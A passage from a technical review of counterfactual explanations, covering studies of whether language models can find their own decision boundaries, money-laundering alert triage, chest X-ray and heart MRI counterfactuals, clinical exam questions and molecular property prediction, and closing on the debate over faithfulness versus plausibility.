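Karvonen and colleagues are more cautious about the explanations that the investigating model writes afterwards. They find many compelling but expect a good number to be partly wrong, so they score predictions only against the measured outcomes. They also tested three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity, and none helped another language model predict which edits would change the behaviour, so for now there seems to be no good substitute for running the edit.

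A complete investigation costs $1 to $2. The same approach should be cheaper for the FOMC classifier, which normally gives the same label every time, so it needs only one run per edit. But the investigating model still chooses what to test, so it can miss an unusual cue, as Polyjuice can.

Feedback from the classifier can also help a language model make a successful edit smaller. In one of the iFlip prompts, Wang and colleagues tell the model that the classifier now gives the desired label, state the classifier's confidence, and ask for a version closer to the original that keeps the label.

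### Ranking causes without needing a flip

Gat and colleagues ask a language model to change one concept in a text, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review, and keep other relevant concepts fixed. They then run the model being explained on both versions and take the difference:

$$\text{effect}=f(\tilde x_{t'})-f(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the original and $\tilde x_{t'}$ is the rewrite with the new value of the concept. Every rewrite counts, whether or not the label changes. Suppose a classifier gives "Dated decor and a rude waiter" 1.5 stars. If making the waiter friendly raises the rating to 3.0 and making the decor smart raises it to 1.9, the effects are 1.5 and 0.4. Service therefore affects the rating more than decor here.

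They prove that explanations built from approximate counterfactuals of this kind always rank causes in the right order, on average over the data. Methods that use only observed data, with no causal assumptions, lack this guarantee because an unobserved factor that influences both the concept and the rest of the text can reverse the true order without changing the method's answer.

The guarantee requires a correct causal graph (a diagram of which concepts influence which) and rewrites that produce the same average prediction as a real intervention on the concept would. A language model that also changes something else breaks the second condition, and the theorem can't be used to detect this.

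The graph matters a great deal for central bank text. In "The Committee judged that strong demand would keep inflation elevated", demand influences inflation. A rewrite meant to measure the total effect of changing demand from strong to weak should also let inflation fall. A rewrite meant to measure only the direct effect should hold inflation fixed, which gives "weak demand would keep inflation elevated". An economist would find that odd, but it is the right sentence for testing whether the classifier responds to the word "strong".

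Gat and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews for which people had written the ideal edits. They explained five models, including BERT and Llama 2, and measured how far each estimated effect was from the one based on the human edit. The average error was 0.32 with ChatGPT's rewrites, or 0.30 when the prompt included three examples. It was 0.66 when the original was compared with a randomly chosen review that had the desired concept value, and 0.52 with the best method for finding similar existing reviews.

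The most accurate generator was a small T5 model trained on human-written pairs, with an error of 0.28. Averaging over ten rewrites lowered the error to 0.24. Experts could therefore improve a specialist generator by writing example edits, though the FOMC data does not yet include any.

### The money-laundering study

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports a large gain from checking counterfactuals in a specialist field. Banks' monitoring software produces many alerts about possible money laundering, and investigators must decide which to pursue. In the paper's system, a language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert, cites evidence, and proposes small changes to the facts that would reverse the recommendation.

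The reported flip rate is 0.28 for the language model alone, 0.41 when it can retrieve policies and customer records, and 0.58 when the system also checks its counterfactuals. A separate validator, which can be a set of rules or a small scoring model, decides whether a change counts as a flip, so the rate doesn't measure changes in the language model's own recommendation. The full system accepts only candidates that change the validator's result by enough, and the flip rate counts the alerts that have such a candidate. Using the same test to select candidates and to score them therefore accounts for some of the rise from 0.41 to 0.58.

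Another measure comes closer to testing the language model. Torres and colleagues removed an important piece of evidence, ran the model again, and looked at whether it stopped citing that evidence and adjusted its reasons or decision. The score rose from 0.57 with retrieval alone to 0.76 with the checks. But a separate program already rejects citations of missing evidence, so the citation half of this test is easy to pass.

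The alerts were synthetic, and the paper doesn't name the language models or give sample sizes or error bars for these results. The results are reasonable evidence that a system can filter its counterfactuals against a second model, but they don't establish that those counterfactuals explain the first model.

### Can a model find its own decision boundary?

A language model that explains its own decision has to predict how it would respond to a different input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this ability on data simple enough to check completely. Their income data has two features, age (80 values) and education (24 levels), which gives 1,920 possible people. Each model predicted whether each of these people earned more than $50,000. The researchers therefore knew each model's answer for every input and could find the smallest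 change that would flip any prediction.

They then asked the model for a counterfactual and tested it in a new conversation, so that the earlier prediction couldn't influence the model's new one. On average, 97% of the counterfactuals worked when they asked for a change that would flip the prediction, but only 36% worked when they asked for the smallest such change.

The counterfactuals from the simple request were usually much larger than necessary. Mayne and colleagues measured this by the excess distance:

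$$\text{excess}=d(z,z')-d(z,z_M)$$

where $z$ is the original, $z'$ is the model's counterfactual and $z_M$ is the closest input that flips the prediction. The distance $d$ averages the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, so adding 20 years and leaving education alone gives a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{20}{79}\approx 0.13$. If five years would have been enough, the smallest distance is 0.03 and the excess is about 0.10.

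OpenAI's o3 flipped every prediction on all three datasets when given the simple request, but its average excess ranged from 0.16 on income to 0.50 on heart disease. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. That house flips the prediction, but anyone could have guessed this without knowing anything about o3.

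The failed minimal counterfactuals are worse, because they misdescribe the model. Suppose a doctor is told that a model would have rated a patient low-risk with a blood pressure of 110, when it would still have rated the patient high-risk. The doctor would then misunderstand what the model responds to. The successful ones were close to the boundary, with an average excess of 0.02 or less for o3. But across all datasets, the language models as a group found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time.

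Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause:

- **Unstable decisions.** If a model's answers varied with the wording of the question, no counterfactual could be reliable. But when they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.
- **Trouble with distances.** Some models were poor at identifying the closest of four options, but o3 got this right every time and still failed at the main task.
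- **No attempt at self-prediction.** In 30 samples of its written reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never asked how it would itself respond to the edited input. It often wrote as if it were explaining some other model.

Telling DeepSeek-R1 to predict its own responses barely helped. The flip rate on house prices rose from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

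### Larger models and prompts for reasons

Kalyvas and colleagues tested how often models could flip their own labels on film reviews and pairs of sentences. They used four Llama 3 models and six Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The flip rate, which they call faithfulness, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Averaged over three prompts, the smallest Llama model flipped 4% of its labels on film reviews and the largest flipped 89%.

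The trend can't continue much further, because the largest models already flip about 90%. It also levels off within the study. With the basic prompt on film reviews, Llama's flip rate rose only from 80% to 82% as the model size increased from 8 to 70 billion parameters.

Larger models also made a larger share of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. For Llama on film reviews, the share rose from 33% to 50%. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at identifying the evidence behind their decisions. It could also mean that larger models are better at guessing which words a person would mark.

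These results look much better than those of Mayne and colleagues, even though both studies asked for minimal edits. The tasks differ in how precisely a model must locate its decision boundary. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" takes a film review well past the boundary, and Kalyvas and colleagues checked only that the edited text stayed close to the original, not whether a smaller edit would also have worked. Turning a hawkish sentence into a dovish one may be similar, but turning it into a neutral one could be harder because the edit can go too far and make the sentence dovish.

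When the prompt told a model to list the words behind its decision and change only those, the edits looked more human but, according to Kalyvas and colleagues, flipped fewer labels. In their detailed results, however, the flip rate fell in 9 of 20 settings and rose in 11 compared with the basic prompt, and the average hardly changed (63% against 62%). The pattern they describe is clearest for the three largest Qwen models, whose average flip rate across both tasks fell from 90% to 84% while the share of edits in human-marked passages rose from 46% to 53%.

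For those models, the prompt made the edits more plausible but less effective. A list of reasons tends to contain the words a person would choose, and the prompt keeps the model from editing anything else. If the decision also depends on a word that isn't on the list, the list doesn't fully explain the decision, even if it looks convincing. The edited review will then look sensible but keep its label.

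The lower flip rate may also be due to smaller edits, as in the income experiment, and this study can't separate the two possible causes. The flip rate also doesn't show which prompt is more faithful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on clinical decisions, likewise separates whether the cited facts support a model's answer from whether the model can find a realistic change that would lead to a different answer.

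Reversing the order, so that the model edits first and gives reasons afterwards, helps modestly. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write a counterfactual and checked whether it flipped the label. If it did, they gave the model both texts and had it name the words that had mattered most. To score these words, they masked them and had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment.

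Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose two words in sentences from film reviews. Changing those words reversed the label 77% of the time when GPT-4o chose them without a counterfactual, and 82% or 84% of the time when it had one available. On short product reviews, the difference was at most one percentage point. The study used 100 texts per dataset, so the gains of five to seven points could be due to chance.

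### Newer models and specialist text

Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and all ten models in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues date from 2024, although the study appeared in September 2026. The newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. In their tests, more capable models weren't consistently better at explaining themselves, so later models may still have the problem.

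*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which has the same first author as the study of decision boundaries, includes newer models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests explanations written in ordinary prose. Other language models tried to predict each model's answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

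$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% achieves a third of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. This suggests that models have some access to information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

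Some explanations were badly misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. GPT-5.2's explanations misled all five predicting models in about 8% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5's did so in about 6%.

These results are compatible with the failures on income data. A model's rough account of its own reasons can help someone predict its decisions, but writing a minimal counterfactual requires knowing exactly where the decision changes. The similar questions also came from existing data, so the study doesn't test whether the newer models can write counterfactuals.

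Training may improve self-prediction. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their prompt experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on prompts from a source outside the training data. Training them to write explanations had mixed results, and whether better self-prediction would lead to better counterfactuals remains to be tested.

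None of these studies of self-explanation used specialist prose. The medical questions describe patients with a handful of features in simple sentences, and the other texts are reviews and everyday statements. The 25 FOMC sentences are real specialist text, but GPT-4o was explaining another classifier's labels. A bank that uses a current language model to label policy statements could run its own test. It could ask the model for the smallest rewrite that would change the label, then submit that rewrite in a new conversation. If the label changes, the bank could undo the edits one at a time to see whether a smaller rewrite would have been enough.

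## What happens in medical imaging, clinical text and chemistry?

Specialist terms in text correspond to anatomical structures in medical images, such as heart chambers, and to groups of atoms in chemistry. These parts have to fit together physically. For example, heart muscle encloses blood, and a carbon atom forms four bonds. A program can check some of these rules, so part of plausibility is easier to ensure here than in a sentence about interest rates. However, a counterfactual can still be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse.

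### Image generators can add features of their own

As with handwritten digits, a plain search over the pixels of an X-ray tends to end in an adversarial perturbation, so most generators for medical images use a surrogate model. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, use an autoencoder, as REVISE does. With $E$ as the encoder and $D$ as the decoder, their method moves the code $z$ of an X-ray $x$ in the direction that lowers the classifier's score $f$ for a disease:

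$$x'_\lambda=D\big(z-\lambda\,\nabla_z f(D(z))\big),\qquad z=E(x)$$

A larger $\lambda$ moves the code further. Decoding a series of steps gives the frames of a short looping video in which the evidence for the disease fades.

An image generator, like REVISE's decoder, can change things that the classifier ignores. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise images taken with a device in the emergency room, where pneumonia was more common. Suppose a classifier relies only on the traces that device leaves in an image, and a doctor asks what would have made it label an image healthy. In the training images, clear lungs tend to appear with other devices, so a generator might both remove the traces and clear the lungs. The label would change because the traces were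 gone, but the doctor would see the lungs clear and conclude that the classifier examines lungs.

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, make a similar point about generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator creates images and a second network is trained to tell them from real ones. A GAN can learn to turn healthy X-rays into pneumonia X-rays without using the classifier it is meant to explain. Its images then explain nothing about the classifier, which may ignore some signs of the disease, for instance because they are redundant. Mertes and colleagues add the classifier's decision to the training objective. This pushes the generator towards images that the classifier gives the intended label, but the rest of the objective still rewards every typical sign of pneumonia, including any that the classifier ignores.

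It can be hard to tell whether a feature in a counterfactual image reflects what the classifier learned or what the image generator learned. In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN on chest X-rays and the labels that a classifier gave them. They searched the generator's internal codes for the directions that moved the classifier's output most. One counterfactual for an enlarged heart contained a pacemaker that the original lacked. Atad and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier associates pacemakers with heart disease. They may be right, but pacemakers are presumably more common in X-rays of enlarged hearts, so the generator could have learned the association independently of the classifier. Erasing the pacemaker and running the classifier again would help show whether the classifier responds to it.

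Radiologists listed the main signs of three conditions, looked for them in edited versions of ten healthy X-rays, and found most of the signs. This supports the images' plausibility to experts, but it doesn't show which signs changed the classifier's output and which only appeared alongside them.

### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports a test of the looping videos with two radiologists, one with 2 years of experience and the other with 12. They looked at 240 X-rays in which a classifier had found one of six conditions. Half were false positives. Each radiologist saw every prediction twice, once with three maps of the pixels that had influenced the classifier and once with the video and a map of the changes. They rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. An ideal explanation would lead them to rate every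 correct prediction 5 and every false one 1.

Compared with the maps, the videos slightly raised the radiologists' confidence in correct positive predictions, by 0.15 points ($p=0.01$). Confidence in false positives was 0.04 points higher with the videos ($p=0.57$), so there is no sign that the videos helped the radiologists reject mistakes.

To help a radiologist tell right from wrong, an explanation has to raise confidence in correct predictions by more than it raises confidence in false ones. That difference is 0.11 points. The published $p$-values fit about 240 ratings of each kind, and the standard deviations are 0.95 and 1.06, so the standard error of the difference is roughly

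$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95^2}{240}+\frac{1.06^2}{240}}\approx 0.09$$

The difference is little more than one standard error and could easily be chance. Results were better for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. But this was the best of the six conditions, with only about 40 ratings of each kind. The more experienced radiologist, E.Z., has the same initials as a co-author of the paper that introduced the method, so the readers may not have been independent.

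The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted to deliver drugs into a vein, for a mass. The video then showed the port shrinking. Ports don't shrink, so the image was medically absurd, but it showed the radiologist that the classifier hadn't found a tumour. One radiologist also came to believe that the classifier was detecting pneumothorax (air around the lung) from the chest tube used to treat it.

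Both interpretations could be right, but the study didn't test them. The researchers didn't rerun the classifier with only the port or only the tube removed, or ask the radiologists to predict its output for new images. The confidence ratings can't replace these tests, because a video whose changes came mostly from the decoder might be just as convincing.

### Hearts assembled from several patients

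*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) creates counterfactuals by copying parts from real scans, without a decoder. Its classifier predicts high blood pressure from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) videos of the heart. A program outlines three structures: the cavity of the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber), the muscle around it, and the cavity of the right ventricle. The user chooses a scan and replaces any combination of these structures with the same structures from people who got the opposite prediction. If the prediction changes, the recombined scan is a counterfactual. The swapped parts must have caused the change because the rest of the scan stays the same.

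The researchers took 21 scans that were predicted to show high blood pressure and 79 that were not. Swapping all seven combinations of structures in both directions gave 23,226 recombined scans. Replacing more structures flipped more labels. Replacing only the muscle flipped none, although doctors expect high blood pressure to thicken it.

A children's cardiologist and a data scientist who works on heart imaging discussed the method in three meetings of about an hour each and found that they could reason with the scans. The cardiologist pointed out that if the classifier were relying only on fat under the skin, it probably wouldn't matter which part of the heart was replaced. Failed attempts to change the classifier's output are therefore useful too, because if a different heart never changes the output, the classifier is probably relying on something else in the scan.

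But the expert also objected that an edited image is "not what a real person looks like". The muscle and the cavity share a boundary, so one can't change without the other. Each part came from a real patient, and the outlining program could still find the parts after the swap, so the scans passed the automatic check even though the expert rejected them. RELITC's rewrites had a similar problem, because they put genuine central banking terms in the wrong places.

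The bad fit also makes the scans weaker evidence about the classifier. The muscle's thickness depends on where the cavity ends, so a swap that leaves the cavity alone may hardly change the thickness. The classifier might ignore thickness, or it might never have received a clear example of a thinner wall. In this case a more plausible edit would also test the classifier better, but it would be less minimal, because Guo and colleagues would have to alter the tissue around the muscle as well.

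The classifier was also weak. Given one patient with high blood pressure and one without, it would score the first higher only about 65% of the time.

### Building the image from the classifier alone

A method from September 2026 drops both the decoder and the requirement that images look real. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that a generator explains one opaque model with another. Their method works as follows:

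1. For each image that the classifier labels diseased, a program called ReX covers up different parts and finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the label.
2. Given an image labelled healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased image and looks up its set of pixels.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the point where those pixels were centred.
4. It shifts the pixel values inside the rectangle step by step towards the values in the set, and runs the classifier after each step.
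5. If the label still hasn't changed, it tries a larger rectangle.

A doctor can also choose the location, for example to ask whether a change in one particular structure would be enough.

Kelly and colleagues argue that a counterfactual has to be clinically plausible if it is meant to model a disease, but not if it is meant to audit a classifier. If a small, medically meaningless change makes the classifier produce the label "tumour", the auditor has found a fault in the classifier.

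They tested the method on 560 brain scans that a classifier had labelled tumour-free. The better of two versions, which uses pixels that are both necessary and sufficient for the label, found a nearby counterfactual for 85% of the scans. It did so for 67% of 277 skin lesion images, under a looser limit on distance. A GAN and a diffusion model (a more recent kind of image generator) changed the label of more skin images when large changes were allowed, but some of the diffusion model's images showed a completely different lesion. The GAN's counterfactuals also resembled one another much more than the original images did, which suggests that it had learned one standard way to change the label.

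Leaving out the generator removes one source of misleading detail. However, adversarial attacks also flip labels with small changes. The method keeps the pixel values from the diseased image but discards their arrangement, so it transfers the tumour's shades but not its shape. A patch in those shades might therefore flip the label for reasons that have little to do with how the classifier recognises real tumours. Kelly and colleagues leave testing the images with clinicians to future work.

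### Small changes to a patient's story

In clinical text, the facts about a patient have to fit together. *Beyond Accuracy*, also from September 2026, gave six language models 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. After answering a question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified other answer correct, then answer the changed question. The attempt counted as valid if the model chose the specified answer and the change was plausible and limited in scope, which is a stricter measure than the flip rate.

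One question asks for a dose of the blood thinner heparin. The patient weighs 50 kg, the drug spreads through 60 mL per kilogram of body weight, and the target is 0.5 units per mL, so the dose is $60\times50\times0.5=1{,}500$ units. To make 3,000 units the correct answer, the model MedGemma changed the weight to 100 kg. This is a good counterfactual, and its arithmetic is easy to check, since doubling the weight doubles the dose.

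Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) were valid. Models that answered the original questions well were often poor at changing them:

| Model | Correct answers | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

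MedGemma and OpenBioLLM are both medical models, so training on the field's texts doesn't guarantee success.

In 57% of the failures, the edit did not change the answer. GPT-4o mini, for instance, turned a 24-year-old man with signs of bowel disease into a woman, which was realistic but made no difference to its answer. Another 26% changed too much, and 15% only restated the target answer. The typical failure here was a sensible edit that did not change the answer, whereas the central bankers often saw rewrites that flipped the label but made little sense.

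The low success rate is partly due to the design. The target was always the first listed option that differed from the model's answer, whether or not a small change could lead to it. One option in the heparin question was 30 units, which would be right only for a patient weighing 1 kg. The judging was automatic, without clinicians, and GPT-4o mini, itself one of the six models, made 837 of the 900 plausibility judgements. No attempt failed for being implausible, but this may be mainly because the judge was lenient.

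The study doesn't claim to measure faithfulness. A valid attempt shows where the model's answer changes, but an odd edit would count as a failure even if it exposed a real quirk in the model. Nobody checked the new answers against medical fact, so a "valid" counterfactual could be based on an error the model had learned.

Another test added a sentence about the patient's race and sex, which should usually not change the answer. It changed 20% of answers across 5,400 comparisons. Some edits produced nonsense, such as a 45-year-old white man who "presents with" a 25-year-old woman. The models also answered with some randomness, so part of the 20% may have nothing to do with race or sex.

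### Molecules have a grammar

An atom's valence is the number of bonds it can form, usually four for carbon, two for oxygen and one for hydrogen. A generator can reject any edit that breaks these limits, which guarantees one part of plausibility. *MPGE* (2026) mentions two generators that do this. MEG learns to choose among valid changes to a molecule's atoms and bonds. MMACE mutates molecules written in SELFIES, a text notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule.

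A molecule can obey the rules of valence and still be useless. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a generator called CLEAR often passed the validity check because most of its output consisted of disconnected carbon atoms. Chemistry software normally fills unused bonds with hydrogen, so each lone carbon counts as methane. The check also doesn't test whether a molecule is stable or whether anyone could make it.

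*Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to produce counterfactuals closer to what a chemist would accept. An attribution method picks out the 20% of atoms that matter most to the classifier's prediction. The program removes the fragments that contain them and fills the gaps using either CReM or DiffLinker. CReM inserts fragments that occur in the same surroundings in a database of known compounds. DiffLinker, a diffusion model, builds new fragments atom by atom in three-dimensional space. The program then keeps the molecules that change the classifier's label and selects some that are close to the original and different from one another.

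The design resembles RELITC's, since the classifier determines where to edit and the replacement comes from the field's own material. The following results are for a classifier that predicts whether a compound blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells. Blocking it is a warning sign of heart toxicity.

| Method | Flip rate before selection | Similarity to original | Difficulty of synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
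| MMACE | 0.39 | 0.65 | 3.69 |
| Masking with CReM | 0.30 | 0.51 | 3.10 |
| Masking with DiffLinker | 0.61 | 0.41 | 3.63 |
| Nearest real molecule with the other label | 1.00 | 0.30 | 3.14 |

By this automatic estimate, CReM's molecules are about as easy to make as real ones, but they flip the classifier's prediction less often than MMACE's and are less similar to the original molecule. In one example, the classifier had labelled a molecule a hERG blocker, and the attribution method highlighted a positively charged amine (a nitrogen-based group), which is common in such blockers. MMACE's counterfactuals included one with a triple bond inside a ring, which is hard to interpret. CReM replaced the amine with neutral groups, a change that makes chemical sense.

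Replacing parts of a molecule with realistic fragments can also test a model better than the common shortcut of setting an atom's features to zero, which leaves the molecule's shape visible to the model. Janisiów and colleagues took pairs of molecules with a shared core and hid everything else, so a model that predicts solubility should have given both the same value. In pairs whose hidden parts were attached at one point, the average difference was 2.08 with zeroing and 1.68 with CReM, which substitutes realistic fragments. Both differences are well above zero, and CReM produced valid molecules for only 88% of these pairs.

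The researchers also checked whether replacing the atoms the attribution method picked moved the prediction in the expected direction. With CReM, it did 63% to 76% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% expected by chance. The method therefore identifies atoms that affect the model's prediction more often than chance would, but it also makes many mistakes.

### Writing chemists' preferences into the reward

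Another way to satisfy chemists is to reward a generator for what they want. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Global Human-guided Counterfactual Explanations for Molecular Properties via Reinforcement Learning*, took inspiration from the way companies train language models on human feedback. But no chemist rated molecules during training. The researchers wrote down principles and turned them into a formula for scoring each candidate $C$:

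$$\text{score}(C)=\mathbb{I}(C)\,\big[p(C)+10\,\text{cov}(C)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(C)$ is 1 if the candidate molecule $C$ is chemically valid and 0 if it isn't, $p(C)$ is the classifier's probability for the target class, and $\text{cov}(C)$ is the share of original molecules within a set distance of $C$. A valid candidate with a probability of 0.9 that covers 20% of the originals scores 2.9, and an invalid one always scores 0. The aim is to explain the classifier's behaviour on the whole dataset with a set of molecules small enough for a chemist to review in full.

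On a dataset of compounds tested against HIV, ten counterfactual molecules covered 82% of the originals, compared with 76% for the best alternative. However, the distance limit was 0.87 on a scale where 1 means two molecules share no recorded features, so a "covered" original may have little in common with its counterfactual.

Chemists who looked at examples afterwards noted, for instance, that three fused rings in a counterfactual resembled known HIV drugs. This fitted the classifier's prediction that the molecule would be active, though nobody made it to check. Such comments can show whether a classifier's predictions are consistent with chemical knowledge.

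### Would the real molecule have the property?

Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*, call a counterfactual truthful if the model's prediction for the changed molecule is also correct. They treat truthfulness as separate from whether the explanation reflects the model or convinces specialists. Freiesleben used much the same condition to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples.

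For a class label, the new label simply has to be right. For a numerical property, Teufel and colleagues draw an interval around each true value $y$, as wide on either side as the model's error:

$$[\,y-\epsilon,\;y+\epsilon\,],\qquad \epsilon=|y-\hat y|$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction. The counterfactual is truthful if its interval doesn't overlap with the original's. Suppose the original has a true value of 2.0 and a prediction of 2.2, which gives an interval from 1.8 to 2.2. The model predicts 3.0 for the counterfactual. If the true value is 2.9, the interval runs from 2.8 to 3.0 and the counterfactual is truthful. If the true value is only 2.4, the interval runs from 1.8 to 3.0 and it isn't, even though the property did rise a little.

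Molecules are small enough for the researchers to try every change to a single atom or bond that valence allows. They kept the ten changes that moved the prediction most. To remove false counterfactuals, they trained three networks that produced uncertainty estimates with their predictions, and discarded molecules for which the uncertainty was high or the predictions differed.

Measuring truthfulness requires the true property values of molecules that nobody has made. Teufel and colleagues therefore used an estimate of how a compound divides between oil and water, which a formula can calculate for any molecule. About 95% of the counterfactuals were truthful before filtering, and filtering raised that share by roughly five percentage points.

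This is an easy case, since the networks had learned the formula almost perfectly, but the filter still made mistakes. For benzoic acid, it kept a molecule with an unusual arrangement of oxygen atoms and a badly wrong prediction. For aspirin, it discarded the top-ranked candidate, although its prediction was accurate. The filter would probably help less with laboratory measurements of a similar property, where predictions were much less accurate and uncertainty was only weakly related to error (a correlation of 0.15).

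A truthfulness filter can also make explanations less faithful, because it removes false counterfactuals even when they accurately show a model's mistakes.

How far truthfulness can be tested depends on the field. Boge and Mosig point out that a counterfactual is in theory an experimental prediction, because one could make the change and observe the result. Doctors can't reshape a patient's heart to test a classifier, but chemists can often make the altered molecule and measure it. A sentence about interest rates can be tested only by how informed people read it, so its truthfulness is hard to separate from experts' judgement of the class.

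An invented example shows how a counterfactual can be faithful, plausible and false. Imagine a classifier that labels every molecule with a positively charged nitrogen a hERG blocker and every other molecule safe. The original has a charged amine, so the classifier labels it a blocker. Three changes flip the label:

| Change | Faithful? | Plausible to chemists? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral group replaces the amine | Yes | Yes | No, the new molecule still blocks the channel |
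| A neutral group replaces the amine, and an acid group appears elsewhere | Less so, because the classifier ignores the acid | Yes | Yes, because the acid weakens binding |
| A strained ring with a triple bond and no charge replaces the amine | Yes | No | Unknown, because nobody can make it |

The first change isolates what the classifier responds to, and making the same change in other molecules would flip their labels too. Chemists would find it convincing because they know charged amines are common in blockers. But other parts of this molecule also bind to the channel, so removing the charge wouldn't stop it from blocking the channel. The classifier and the chemists are relying on the same rule of thumb, and only a laboratory measurement would show that it fails here.

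## When should faithfulness come first, and when plausibility?

When a classifier and the experts in its field rely on different rules, an explanation has to sacrifice either faithfulness or plausibility, and researchers disagree about which.

### Three positions and an objection

Altmeyer and colleagues put faithfulness first. They want a counterfactual to be only as plausible as the model allows, because otherwise nobody could use counterfactuals to tell a good classifier from a bad one. They allow some balancing of the two "if needed", for example with ECCCo+, which is usually more plausible than ECCCo but occasionally slightly less faithful.

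Others aim for a balance from the start. Rizzo and colleagues describe an explanation as evidence from the model plus the meaning a person gives it. On this view, evidence that a doctor can't interpret isn't yet an explanation. They rank faithfulness higher than plausibility, but hope to build trust in biomedicine by balancing the two.

It is hard to turn "balance" into a rule for a generator. In the earlier example with one feature, real examples of the target class lay at 4, 5 and 6, and the model's own samples at 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a generator minimises implausibility plus unfaithfulness. For any candidate $x$ between 3 and 4, the total is

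$$(5-x)+(x-2)=3$$

which is the lowest possible. The generator could therefore return 3.5, which falls in the gap between the two groups and is typical of neither. Showing the user two counterfactuals, one at 2 and one at 5, would be more informative than this compromise.

A stricter view is that an explanation must be plausible to be useful. The survey *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility necessary for all purposes of explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people need plausibility to make sense of an explanation, so an implausible one can't be useful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps plausibility as a criterion because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. This view has some merit, because a central banker who takes an odd rewrite for a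 software glitch will learn nothing from it, even if it exposes a real fault in the classifier.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh take the opposite view in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). They recommend against using plausibility at all to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. They cite a review in which it was the most common of 12 criteria, used by 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation. Their main objection, which applies even to faithful explanations, is that choosing a method for its plausibility will produce more cases where a wrong prediction comes with a convincing explanation.

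Some simple arithmetic shows why this is a problem for an expert who works with a model. Suppose there are two classes and the model is right with probability $m$. The expert accepts a correct prediction with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, and otherwise chooses the other class. Together they are right with probability

$$ma+(1-m)(1-b)$$

If the model is right 80% of the time and its explanations are so convincing that the expert accepts 95% of all predictions, right or wrong, the pair is right 77% of the time, which is slightly worse than the model alone. If the expert still accepts 95% of the correct predictions but only half of the wrong ones, the pair is right 86% of the time. When the expert accepts correct and wrong predictions at the same rate ($a = b$), the pair can never beat a model that is right more than half the time.

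Jin and colleagues accept that plausible explanations are understandable, but they also argue that implausible ones can be. To understand the X-ray video of the shrinking port, for example, an expert has to see what changed but doesn't have to agree that the change makes sense.

Plausibility still has a smaller but useful role. An expert's sense of it would help to catch errors if explanations looked sensible when the model was right and odd when it was wrong. This depends on a generator that doesn't make the odd explanations look sensible.

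### Is expert agreement evidence of faithfulness?

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model, so agreement with it reveals nothing about how the model works. That is a little too strong. Bayes' rule shows when an expert's approval counts as evidence:

$$\frac{P(F\mid A)}{P(\text{not }F\mid A)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(A\mid \text{not }F)}$$

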